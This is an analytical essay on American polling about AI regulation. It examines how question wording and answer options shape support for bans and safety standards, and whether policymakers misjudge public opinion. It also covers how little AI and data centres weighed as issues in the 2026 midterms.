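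Answers about data centres also depended on the alternative offered. Support for keeping data centres out fell by 19 points when the competing option came with guardrails, which here included job protections such as worker retraining. The institute wrote that majorities of both parties, 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans, accept a local data centre with guardrails. But the only alternative in that question was a data centre without AI rules, so respondents could not refuse one altogether. When they could, 44% of Democrats accepted the data centre and 44% refused it, while 54% of Republicans accepted it.

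The institute interprets its ban result as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition, and its numbers support that reading. An advocate could still cite the 63% in a negotiation to warn that most voters would rather stop development than leave it unregulated. But a politician who proposed the ban would face opponents offering standards, and in the survey the ban gets a fifth of the vote when standards are an alternative.

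### Eight questions about oversight

The institute also asked eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. It presents this as evidence that the result does not depend on framing. Supporters did outnumber opponents by at least five to two on every question. But the questions describe different policies, so the 19-point range mixes the effect of wording with differences in support for the policies themselves. The 59% was for a programme in which the government works with companies to test models for national security risks. A bill that would require safety tests before release got 71%, even though the question included a warning that it might slow innovation and give the government too much control.

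The five forced choices among the eight questions are easier to interpret. No regulation attracted 8% of respondents, a general focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly 19%, light-touch oversight, with the government stepping in mainly after problems occur, 20%, voluntary review 22% and standards led by companies 24%. Support for oversight fell from 78% to 62% across the same comparisons, so the institute's most favourable figure comes from the question with the least popular alternative. In the voluntary review question, which is closer to the choices officials actually face, 65% wanted required review, a smaller lead than 78% to 8% but still a wide one.

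Poll results can depend heavily on which answers a pollster adds together, as with a question on state AI laws. Half of respondents would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation, 20% would let them set their own rules with no such limit, and 16% would not let them regulate it at all. The institute added the first two groups and reported that 70% want states to keep some authority. Adding the first and last groups instead gives 66% whose answers leave no role for state rules once Congress has acted. Both majorities depend on the first group, whose members may not have thought about what should happen to existing state laws when a federal one passes.

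The institute overstates some of its findings about Republicans. One heading reads that among Republicans "every oversight measure tested clears 65%". The eight measures listed under it do, but the previous page gives 61% for government-led safety standards and 49% for working with other countries on shared standards. AIPI's full results also show 62% for required review and 64% for a review like the one for new drugs. The institute also puts the widest gap between the parties at 11 points, on export controls, but the gap was 17 points on choosing a ban over no regulation, with 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans in favour of the ban. Most Republicans in the survey did want oversight, but their support was less uniform than the institute claims.

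### Middle answers and missing answers

Two surveys from the summer of 2023 gave seemingly conflicting results on whether Americans wanted AI to slow down. In the AIMS survey, 49% said that development was too fast, while in AIPI's first poll 72% favoured slowing it down and 8% preferred speeding it up. AIMS respondents could also say that the pace was fine (30%), that it was too slow (2.5%) or that they were not sure (19%).

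Among people who picked a direction, 95% in the AIMS survey and 90% in AIPI's poll favored slower development. The surveys differ in how many people picked a direction, and much of that difference probably comes from whether respondents could say that the pace was fine. A question about whether to slow down or speed up counts a mild preference for caution as support for slowing down, so 49% is the better estimate of how many people were dissatisfied with the pace.

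The AIMS respondents also answered YouGov's question on a six-month pause, and 69% supported the pause. Only 49% thought that development was too fast, so at least 20% of respondents backed a pause without saying that AI was moving too fast. Many of them probably had no firm view and thought a six-month wait was harmless, though people can also reasonably want a pause purely as a precaution.

Middle options do not always reduce the share on the cautious side. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) let people say they were equally concerned and excited about AI in daily life, and 37% did, while 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. The AI Policy Institute asked a similar question that month with a "totally neutral" option, and found 19% neutral, 56% concerned and 18% excited. More people chose Pew's middle option, and Pew found half as much excitement but almost as much concern.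 On this evidence, the concerned majority is not due to a lack of moderate answers.

Leaving out "not sure" can even work against advocates of stronger AI measures. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports a 2025 Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% preferred fast progress despite possible mistakes. Those shares add up to 100%, which leaves no room for undecided respondents. A Gallup poll that asked about a similar choice but allowed unsure answers found that 9% favored speed and 11% were unsure. The wordings differ too much for an exact comparison, but undecided respondents in the Axios Harris poll may have added more to the minority than to the majority.

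Even people who choose an answer may have had no opinion before they were asked. In 1978 George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975. No such act existed, but about a third gave an opinion anyway. People in this position fall back on something they do have a view about, such as whether they trust the government, so their answers are not random. In AI polls this would make the general direction of opinion fairly steady and answers about particular policies less so, which is roughly the pattern in the June survey.

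Some broad judgments about AI also fluctuate. Napolitan News Service (2026) has asked registered voters whether programs such as ChatGPT are good or bad for America. The two answers were almost tied in June 2023, "good" led by 20 points in July 2025, and the two were level again at 39% each in March 2026. Pew's measure of concern barely changed over the same period, so worry about AI seems more stable than judgments of its overall value.

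The best way to check for opinions that a questionnaire might have created is to ask people a question without offering answers. For Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), 1,087 adults spoke into a microphone about how they felt about AI, and the firm sorted their replies into categories. The largest group, at 33%, was concerned but had mixed feelings. Lack of regulation was among the most common worries, along with job loss and misinformation, so some people think of regulation without being prompted. The poll doesn't show how many would favour any particular rule, and its figures depend on how the firm sorted the replies.

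### What a margin of error covers

The AI Policy Institute gives its June survey of 1,007 people a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. For a share near one half, a simple random sample of that size would have a 95% margin of about 3.1 points (0.98 divided by the square root of the sample size). A margin of 4.2 points corresponds to a simple random sample of about 540 people, so after weighting, the survey is only as precise as a random sample roughly half its size.

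The survey loses precision because weighting makes some respondents count for much more than others. In the crosstabs, 184 respondents, or 18% of the sample, did not report voting in 2024, and weighting reduced them to about 5%. The 55 Hispanic respondents were weighted to represent 11% of the electorate, twice their share of the sample. If the same loss of precision applies to the 339 Republicans, their margin of error is about seven points, which is too wide to show whether a measure with 66% Republican support is really more popular than one with 61%.

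A poll can have a smaller published margin of error without being a better poll. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a margin of 4.7 points for 1,004 likely voters, equivalent to a random sample of about 435. Napolitan's poll of 1,000 registered voters has a margin of 3.1 points, exactly what the formula gives with no allowance for weighting. Pollsters who publish larger margins may just be more candid about their error. In the notes to its May poll, Fox News warns that question wording and order can influence results on top of sampling error.

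No version of the margin of error accounts for error caused by relying on volunteers. The margin describes how much a result would vary by chance if the pollster drew another sample in the same way. New samples from the same panels would repeat any error caused by using volunteers, and making the samples larger would not remove it. In a 2023 comparison of surveys with known facts about the population, the Pew researchers Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau found an average error of 5.8 points in opt-in samples and 2.6 points in probability panels. The opt-in errors were largest for young adults and Hispanic adults.

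The institute defends its results by citing a 2023 study in which it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar answers. This shows that the institute's panels were not unusual among opt-in panels, but it can't rule out an error common to all such panels, since YouGov's respondents are volunteers too.

The June answers from young people look suspect for this reason. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 46% supported the bill to require safety tests before release and 32% opposed it, compared with 83% and 4% among those aged 65 and over. When the Annenberg centre asked its probability panel about regulation that summer, age made almost no difference. The results may differ because one survey covered voters and the other all adults, or because the questions were different, but careless answers from young volunteers would also produce the age gap seen in June. If carelessness is the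 cause, the June survey probably understates support for safety testing.

Respondents in paid online panels are often careless. Lundgren and Tallberg included a question that told people to ignore its apparent subject and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and 43.5% of the Americans failed to do so. When the researchers excluded everyone who failed, preferences became slightly stronger, so inattentive people had added noise to the results without pushing them in one direction.

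### Questions that state a cost

Majority support for a policy can disappear when the question mentions a drawback. In January 2003, according to Pew, 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% favoured it if American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Opponents of AI rules expect support to fall in a similar way once people hear about slower innovation or Chinese competition. The June survey's three questions on standards and bans can't test this because none of them mentions a drawback, although the institute wrote that it had included the counterargument to regulation.

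Support for AI rules falls little when the question mentions slower development. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports the Gallup poll, which the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American competitiveness in technology, helped to conduct. Of those polled, 80% would accept slower development to keep rules for safety and data security, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. The poll also found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% must have held both views.

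However, that poll asked about *maintaining* rules without naming any. The wording implies that the rules already exist, which makes keeping them sound like the safe choice. The 77% in the Axios Harris poll is also partly due to wording, because the question contrasted getting AI right with rushing and making mistakes. Both results show that people will accept some delay for the sake of safety, but not how long a delay they would tolerate.

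The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives respondents much more information before asking for a decision. It briefs them on each proposal and shows them arguments for and against it that experts on both sides have reviewed. Its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025. One proposal would make AI programs pass a government test before use if they make decisions that can change people's lives, for example in hiring or health care. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found arguments against regulating such programs convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing, so at least 36% must have found arguments on both sides convincing. In the end,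 79% favoured the test (84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats), compared with 81% of all respondents in 2024.

This is the strongest evidence that support for compulsory testing is more than a first reaction, because people heard the best case against it, often accepted that the case had merit, and still supported testing. The result applies to AI that screens job applicants or loan requests, though, not directly to the most advanced general models. It also shows what people think after a balanced briefing, which few voters will get during a campaign. The respondents again came from opt-in panels.

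Lundgren and Tallberg instead ran a conjoint experiment, in which people saw two invented proposals for regulating AI side by side and chose the one they preferred. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random to isolate the effect of each. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries each compared nine pairs. Because everyone had to choose, a habit of approving of everything could not affect the result. The researchers also asked for ratings, and Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than people elsewhere did, which illustrates why ratings alone are a poor guide.

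Aiming for safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points overall and by 16.8 points in the United States. The effect was 22 points in Britain, but only 3 points in India and about 1 in China, too small to distinguish from zero. These averages include the roughly three in seven pairs in which both proposals had the same aim. In the other pairs, Americans must have chosen safety roughly 65% of the time. That is a clear preference, but weaker than the 77% in the Axios Harris poll, which described fast development as a risk of mistakes.

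The experiment gives much less support to another popular claim, that Americans want the government and not companies to set the rules. A proposal's chances among Americans rose by less than 3 points when the government wrote the rules. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, government-led standards beat company-led ones by 62% to 24%, but that question also mentioned risks to national security and had the companies judging their own compliance. In Gallup's survey, which allowed several answers, 54% were willing to let the government write rules and 53% to let companies write shared ones. Asked who should run safety tests, 72% chose independent experts and 48% chose the government. Americans want someone to check AI systems, but which body they choose depends heavily on the options the question offers.

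Losing ground to China is a more serious drawback than delay, and pollsters have tested it less. The June survey's question on shared international safety standards included a warning that adversaries like China would continue without restrictions, and 55% of respondents were in favour, with 26% against. Of the safety measures in the survey, only the ban had lower support, and only when standards were offered as an alternative. The Maryland researchers asked about a treaty to ban weapons that can fire without human control. Majorities found the arguments against it convincing, including that it could give enemies the upper hand, but 74% still wanted the treaty, down from 81% in 2024. Foreign competition reduces support for cooperation but does not eliminate it. None of these polls included a similar warning in a question about a pause or ban that only the United States would observe, where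 the danger of falling behind would be greatest.

### Which majorities hold up

Respondents still preferred safety to speed when questions stated a drawback, presented opposing arguments, or made them choose between randomly built proposals. So step two of the argument holds for mandatory standards, at least in general terms. The size of the majority is less certain, and a politician would do better to plan on 60% or 65% support than on the 86% who agreed that there should be an off switch.

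Step two fails for a general ban on systems more powerful than today's, which most people choose only when the alternative is no regulation. A narrower ban might win more support. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 64% wanted nobody to build superhuman AI yet, on a question with more than two possible answers. Superhuman AI is a smaller and more alarming category than all systems that improve on current ones, and people who think guardrails are enough for the next model might not think they are enough for a machine that outperforms humanity. To test this, a pollster would have to ask a probability panel to choose between a ban on superhuman AI and mandatory standards, and mention China to a random half of the sample.

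## Whether policymakers misjudge what the public wants

Politicians and their staff often misjudge public opinion, and on many issues they overestimate how conservative voters are. However, no published study appears to have asked them to estimate public support for an AI measure. The advocates' claim that policymakers underestimate support for strict AI rules therefore rests on an analogy with other issues. The analogy works better for compulsory safety testing than for a ban.

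To test the claim, researchers have to separate what policymakers want, what they think the public wants and what they think voters will punish. A senator may oppose a safety bill that she knows is popular, or ignore its popularity because she expects nobody to base their vote on it. She hasn't misjudged what the public wants in either case. To detect a misjudgement, researchers have to ask policymakers to estimate public support and compare their estimates with a good poll.

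### Errors on other issues

The best-known study of this kind, *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018), collected 3,765 surveys from American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. It asked them what percentage of people in their district would agree with a policy, and compared their answers with a national survey large enough to estimate opinion in those districts. About a fifth of the politicians approached in 2014 took part.

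| Policy | Leaning | Actual support | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | Liberal | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | Liberal | 57% | 39% |
| Universal healthcare | Liberal | 57% | 43% |
| Same-sex marriage (2014) | Liberal | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always legal | Liberal | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for working undocumented immigrants | Liberal | 46% | 37% |
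| Employers may refuse to cover birth control | Conservative | 44% | 47% |
| Police may question suspected undocumented immigrants | Conservative | 38% | 50% |
| Abolish all federal welfare programmes | Conservative | 9% | 32% |

On every issue the average estimate was too conservative. The politicians' estimates rose and fell with actual support, so they knew roughly which districts were more liberal, but they got the overall level wrong. Republicans made larger errors than Democrats. Republicans put support for background checks at 42% and Democrats put it at 53%, but it was about 84% in both parties' districts. Republicans still made larger errors when Broockman and Skovron looked only at districts where both candidates had answered. Two candidates who give different figures for the same district can't both be right, so flaws in the opinion survey do not explain the difference between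 the parties.

The error also occurs outside the United States. For *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 866 representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found the same conservative bias in a majority of them.

Congressional staff make similar mistakes. In August 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors, the senior aides who use letters, lobbying and polls to advise members on how to vote. Of those who answered, 91% underestimated their constituents' support for background checks and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Only 101 aides from 91 offices took part, fewer than one in ten of those invited. Some errors made constituents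 seem more liberal than they were. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

Lobbyists, civil servants, judges and journalists also misjudge the public, but apparently without an overall conservative slant. Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira asked them for their own views on ten policies and their estimates of public support. In an interview for Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), Furnas said that respondents overestimated support for policies they strongly favoured by about 12 points, and underestimated support for policies they strongly opposed by about the same amount. He added that the choice of policies might explain some of the difference from the studies of politicians.

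Furnas also noted that pundits often call a policy too radical for voters, and that these judgments partly reflect the pundits' own opinions. Advocates of strict AI rules make a similar argument about the Overton window. If commentators influence which proposals seem extreme, their errors could narrow the window even when legislators know their districts well.

Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared 4,852 foreign policy leaders with 13,687 members of the public on 24 questions between 2004 and 2024. The leaders overestimated how isolationist Americans were. They also exaggerated how much the public disagreed with them, unlike the lobbyists and journalists Furnas studied, who exaggerated how much it agreed.

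### Why politicians get it wrong

Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians hear too much from conservatives. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House representative. The gap was wider in districts with a Republican representative, which fits the larger errors of Republican politicians. Gun owners contacted officials nearly twice as often as the general public, and members of the National Rifle Association nearly four times as often. Surveys from 1980 to 1992 show no partisan gap in contact, and politicians in earlier decades do not seem to have had the same bias.

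Congressional aides told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues in interviews that they log calls, emails and letters by issue and position, and that the tallies often go into the advice members get on how to vote. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, describes staff also asking interested groups for their views. An office can do all this carefully and still misjudge what the public wants if the people who contact it and the groups it consults are unrepresentative.

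But American activism can't be the whole explanation, since politicians in four other democracies have the same bias. In addition, the evidence on contact is about members of Congress, while the largest study of errors in judging public opinion covers state politicians.

Lobbying is a second possible cause. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups for information made larger errors about what their constituents wanted. In one experiment, aides were more likely to treat a letter as representative of constituents when it came from businesses than when it came from ordinary people. In another, which concealed each aide's individual answer, about 45% reported changing their mind about legislation after a group gave their boss a campaign contribution.

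Infrastructure spending is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, backed the infrastructure bill then before Congress. If aides got their idea of what voters want mainly from business, they should have overestimated support for such spending, yet nearly all the Republican aides underestimated it.

The third possible cause is projection, or assuming that other people share one's own views. It explains the opposite errors of Democratic and Republican aides on healthcare, and the 12-point errors of lobbyists and journalists. It doesn't explain why Democratic politicians thought their voters were more conservative than they actually were, or why foreign policy leaders underestimated how much the public agreed with them. All three causes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the issue and the people someone meets at work.

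Fear of losing an election does little to help politicians and their aides estimate public opinion accurately. Aides to members in close races were generally no better at it than aides to members with safe seats, and state politicians in competitive districts were only slightly more accurate than others.

### Whether accurate polls correct the error

If policymakers simply lack information, a good poll should change what they do. One did in New Mexico in 2008. The political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled more than 10,000 residents about the governor's spending proposals and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted.

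A later attempt to correct legislators' misperceptions of public opinion failed. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2021) invited 2,346 sitting legislators to look up their constituents' opinions in an online dashboard. According to PoliSciData's summary of the study, 11% looked at the data in the first of two experiments and 2.3% in the second. Those who looked were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions than those who did not.

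The two results are compatible. The New Mexico researchers gave legislators one relevant number shortly before a vote on spending proposals, and most of them probably knew little about local opinion on those proposals. Kalla and Porter offered data on well-known issues, and legislators had to retrieve it themselves. Legislators have less reason to trust outside data on an issue they have heard about from constituents for years, such as gun control, than on a spending bill that no constituent has written to them about.

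Other evidence is discouraging. State politicians who reported conducting more of their own polls were not significantly more accurate, though most had conducted none. Adam Thal, the other guest in the Niskanen Center interview, found that politicians overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially. Correcting them did not change their policy opinions.

AI bills are new, so legislators may be about as unsure of local opinion on them as the New Mexico legislators were on spending. But advocates have mostly published national polls, which do not measure opinion in each member of Congress's district. The New Mexico evidence suggests that advocates would do better to poll the districts of undecided legislators and deliver the results just before a vote.

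### What officials themselves think about AI

Researchers have surveyed officials about AI several times, but only about the officials' own views. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. The share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%.

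State legislators were also fairly open to AI rules. In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026) emailed 7,355 of them and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. From the survey and case studies of state laws, the researchers concluded that AI policy then had broad bipartisan support, even for some of the more contentious kinds of regulation. The response rate was only about 2%, so the people who answered may have been unusually interested in AI.

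HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS*, a survey of congressional aides from early 2026, reported that 57% wanted a combination of federal and state AI rules and 37% wanted federal regulation alone, with almost no difference between the parties. HillFaith gave no sample size, so these figures are only a rough guide.

None of this shows whether officials underestimate public support. If anything, the 74% of local officials who favoured regulation would be more likely to overestimate its popularity, because people who project their views onto the public overestimate support for policies they like. The argument is weaker for Congress, where nobody has measured members' private views in the same way.

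### Whether the conservative error extends to AI

Officials who misjudge voters on left-right issues won't necessarily misjudge them on an issue that divides people differently. In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found that political ideology did not explain who supported AI regulation. People who saw AI as risky and people who knew more about it were more supportive, regardless of their politics. If regulating AI is neither a liberal nor a conservative policy, an official who overestimates how conservative voters are has no reason to overestimate or underestimate support for it.

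The United States only partly fits this description, since Democrats want more AI regulation than Republicans do. Jacobson and colleagues argue that state legislators could cooperate on AI between 2019 and 2022 because neither party had a settled position yet, and that disputes have since become more partisan. As regulating AI comes to look like a Democratic cause, politicians may begin to underestimate support for it, as they do for other Democratic causes. This would make the advocates' claim more plausible now than when they first made it in 2023.

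Kertzer and colleagues use a simple model to predict when people project and when they rely on a stereotype. Leaving out random error, it is

Y = D × E + (1 − D) × S

where Y is an official's estimate of what the public thinks, E is the official's own view, S is the official's stereotype of the public, and D, which runs from 0 to 1, is how similar to the public the official feels. Someone who feels close to voters has a D near 1 and assumes that they agree. Someone who feels remote from them has a D near 0 and falls back on the stereotype.

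Many officials probably feel remote from voters on a subject as technical as AI, so their stereotype of the public should matter a good deal. But nobody has established what that stereotype is. Officials will underestimate support for AI rules if they think the public is indifferent to technology, and overestimate it if they think the public is frightened of machines. The model therefore predicts that officials will misjudge public opinion on AI, but not in which direction.

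Another pattern in Broockman and Skovron's results gives advocates a better analogy because it does not depend on AI being a left-wing issue. Actual support for the nine policies ranged from 9% to 84%, but the politicians' average estimates all fell between 32% and 50%. On average, they underestimated support for the most popular policy and overestimated it for the least popular.

If legislators do the same with AI, they will underestimate support for compulsory safety testing, which 71% of likely voters favoured in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. They will also tend to overestimate support for a general ban on more powerful systems, which only 21% chose over mandatory standards in that survey. The pattern comes from only nine issues, though, and the conservative bias accounts for some of it.

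A legislator could underestimate support for safety testing and still believe that most people favor it. One who disliked testing and made the 12-point error reported in Furnas would put support at about 59%. Testing would look unpopular only if the error were closer to the 36 points reported for background checks.

Lobbying could produce an error of that size, and this is easier to imagine in AI than in many other fields. In the 1990s Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised its members on technical questions. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes lobbyists, companies and outside groups filling the gap. Aides who depend on companies to explain AI may also pick up the companies' idea of what voters want. But advocates of strict rules also bring their polls to legislators, so lobbying could bias legislators' view of public opinion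 in either direction.

### What governments hear when they ask

Governments can also learn what people think by inviting comments, but very few people respond. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 (about one for every million residents) and Colombia 73.

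The American consultation ran from February to March 2024 and covered open model weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download to run and modify a model. The agency in charge announced it in speeches and in the government's official journal. It asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and people left most of the sub-questions unanswered. Colombia published a draft policy two days before its consultation opened and allowed about a week for comments. Six days after the deadline it released a final version with the same structure and content.

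Even the comments officials received could mislead them about public opinion. Individuals sent 74% of the American submissions, and those who commented anonymously strongly favoured open systems. George Washington University's *New Study Shows Public Feedback On AI Is Highly Overlooked By Policymakers* (2025) says that most submissions across the three countries came from academics, firms and policy insiders, which does not fit the American figures. But individuals who find an official notice and answer technical questions about model weights are hardly typical of the public either. An official who relied on these comments could easily conclude that the public wanted fewer restrictions on AI, when polls from the same period showed demand for more.

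Aaronson and Moreno conclude that policymakers are not listening to citizens' concerns. They have good evidence that the American and Colombian governments did little to show that comments had changed anything. Their evidence is weaker for Australia, where the government answered particular submissions and linked its plan for a temporary expert group to what people had asked for. Officials can also ignore a consultation and still know what the public thinks from polls, which are a much better guide than a few hundred volunteers. The study shows that consultations do little to correct a misjudgement of public opinion, but it does not show that officials have misjudged it.

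### Whether policymakers know the polls and discount them

The main rival explanation is that policymakers have read the polls and decided not to act on them. The results have been easy to find. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute graded the leading AI proposals in Washington by how well they matched the answers of 1,118 voters, and Axios published the report card as an exclusive in *How AI policy aligns with what voters want* (2023).

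Some officials have noticed public support for stronger AI measures. In May 2026 Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters were largely "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome". That month The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described politicians adjusting to public opinion on AI. President Trump, who had initially favoured light regulation, was reportedly considering government oversight of new models. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had courted investment in data centres but now called on developers to supply their own energy or pay for new generation.

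The 2025 dispute over preemption supports the same conclusion. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* notes that 17 Republican governors, along with state attorneys general and legislators from both parties, publicly opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. State officials had their own powers to protect, so their opposition is only partial evidence that they were following voters.

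These cases show that prominent officials know voters want some regulation, but not that they know how large the majority is or that it extends to compulsory testing. State politicians underestimated support for background checks on gun buyers by 36 points, even though polls on that question had also been in the news for years. Policymakers can see a national poll and not believe that it describes their own constituents.

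To find out whether legislators misjudge public opinion or know it and discount it, researchers could ask them how many of their constituents support a bill and how many would vote against a member who opposed it. If legislators underestimated support for the bill, that would confirm the advocates' claim. If they estimated support accurately but thought few constituents would vote against a member over it, that would mean they already know what people want but do not expect to lose many votes by ignoring it.

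Discounting a poll can also be sensible. National polls had put support for background checks on private gun sales above 80%, but when Maine held a referendum on requiring them in November 2016, the measure lost with about 48% of the vote. Nevada approved a similar measure the same day by less than one percentage point, though Washington State had passed one with 59% in 2014. By the time people voted, they had heard a campaign against the measure and arguments about its details, which a poll question leaves out. The politicians who had put support at about half were close to the results in Maine and Nevada, though well below the polls. A legislator might expect support for AI testing to shrink in the same way once the industry starts advertising against it.

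Verasight, a polling firm, reported in 2026 that polls of all adults may understate demand for AI regulation among voters. Politicians would therefore be wrong to dismiss such polls just because many of the adults surveyed don't vote. A better reason for doubt is that even supporters of AI rules may give the issue low priority when they vote.

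## How much people care about AI compared with other issues

After the November 2026 midterms, one pollster found that AI drove 1% of votes, while exit polls found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Both findings can be right, because pollsters have several ways to measure how much voters care about an issue. A legislator needs to know which measure shows how many votes she could win or lose over an AI bill.

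### Why a popular bill can cost votes

Support for a bill helps a politician at the polls only if some of the supporters would change their vote over it. Suppose that in a district of 100,000 voters, 70,000 favour an AI safety bill and 20,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would change their vote over the bill, a member who backs it gains 700 votes and loses 1,000. Backing a bill wins votes only if

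S × p > O × q

where S and O are the shares of voters who support and oppose the bill, and p and q are the shares of each group who would change their vote over it.

Gun control is the usual American example, since most people favour background checks but gun owners contact officials more often than other people do.

The formula also shows how much intensity each side needs on AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, mandatory standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. Opponents would have to be almost ten times as likely as supporters to vote on the issue before a politician would lose votes by backing standards. A ban got 21% against 66% for standards, so supporters of a ban would have to be more than three times as likely as supporters of standards to vote on the issue. A small, committed movement might achieve that. The formula leaves out money, which can help either side change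 more votes.

### Four ways to measure salience

Every month Gallup telephones a random sample of about 1,000 adults, asks them to name the most important problem facing the country without giving them a list, and sorts the replies into categories. AI has no category of its own, so answers about it most likely fall under "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup's *Most Important Problem* puts that category at 1% in September 2026, or about ten people. The government and poor leadership came first with 30%, followed by the cost of living with 13%. In Gallup (2026) and later tables, the technology category has not passed 1% in any month since November 2025. This is a strict test, and the environment also got only 1%.

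Listing issues in a poll reminds people of ones they might not have thought of, but they have to choose among them. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters saw 16 issues in random order. Only 1% picked AI as the biggest issue facing the country and another 3% put it second, compared with 29% and 17% for the cost of living. More people pick AI when they can choose more issues. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asks people which five issues the president and Congress should focus on, and 21% included AI in October.

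Pollsters can also ask people to rate each issue separately. Hartig (2026) reports in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Clear majorities in both parties said the same about the future of democracy. Such ratings show which issues people take seriously, but not which they would put ahead of others, because respondents don't have to choose between them.

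The fourth method is a conjoint experiment like Lundgren and Tallberg's, except that people choose between invented candidates instead of invented proposals. Each candidate's party and positions are assigned at random. This method comes closest to measuring what a legislator wants to know, because participants have to weigh AI against party loyalty and the candidates' other positions. But participants learn where each candidate stands on AI, which many voters never do in a real campaign. The main figures from the midterms come from lists and ratings.

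### How 1% and a majority can both be right

Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked voters after the election what had driven their vote. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, called AI "literally the bottom option at one percent" (quoted in Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Christian Britschgi, in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes this majority as voters who called data centres either crucial or a major factor. He also cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% named AI data centres the country's most important issue.

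| Poll | What people answered | Result for AI or data centres | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, September 2026 | The country's most important problem, in their own words | 1% (computers and technology) | Gallup |
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | The biggest issue, from a list of 16 | 1% first, 4% first or second | Echelon Insights |
| NBC News, October 2026 | The most important issue facing the country | 3% (AI data centres) | Reason |
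| Cygnal, after the midterms | What drove their vote | 1% | Mills |
| Navigator, October 2026 | Five issues for the president and Congress | 21% | Navigator Research |
| Exit polls, November 2026 | How much data centres mattered to their vote | Over half, crucial or major factor | CBS News |

A voter might choose her candidate mainly because of prices but also strongly object to a data centre planned near her home. She would name prices to Gallup and Cygnal, and tell an exit pollster that data centres were a major factor. If all voters were like her, nobody would name AI in the Gallup and Cygnal polls, even though 100% would call data centres a major factor in the exit poll.

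The exit polls also asked about data centres, which people can oppose without caring about AI itself. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* lists complaints about electricity costs, land, water and a lack of jobs, although it also finds links to wider fears about AI. A voter who objects to data centres because of her electricity bill has no particular reason to reward a politician for requiring AI safety tests.

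Gallup counts some concern about AI under other issues, but probably not much under unemployment. Someone who fears losing a job to AI and answers "jobs" is counted there, but only 1% of people gave an answer of that kind in September. Even if all of them had AI in mind, the total for AI would be about 2%. More concern about AI could be counted under prices, because 13% named the cost of living and 4% named fuel or oil. Britschgi argues that anger about data centres adds to anger about prices, since voters' main worry about data centres is that they raise electricity bills. He may be right, but the polls do not show how much of the 13% is related to data centres.

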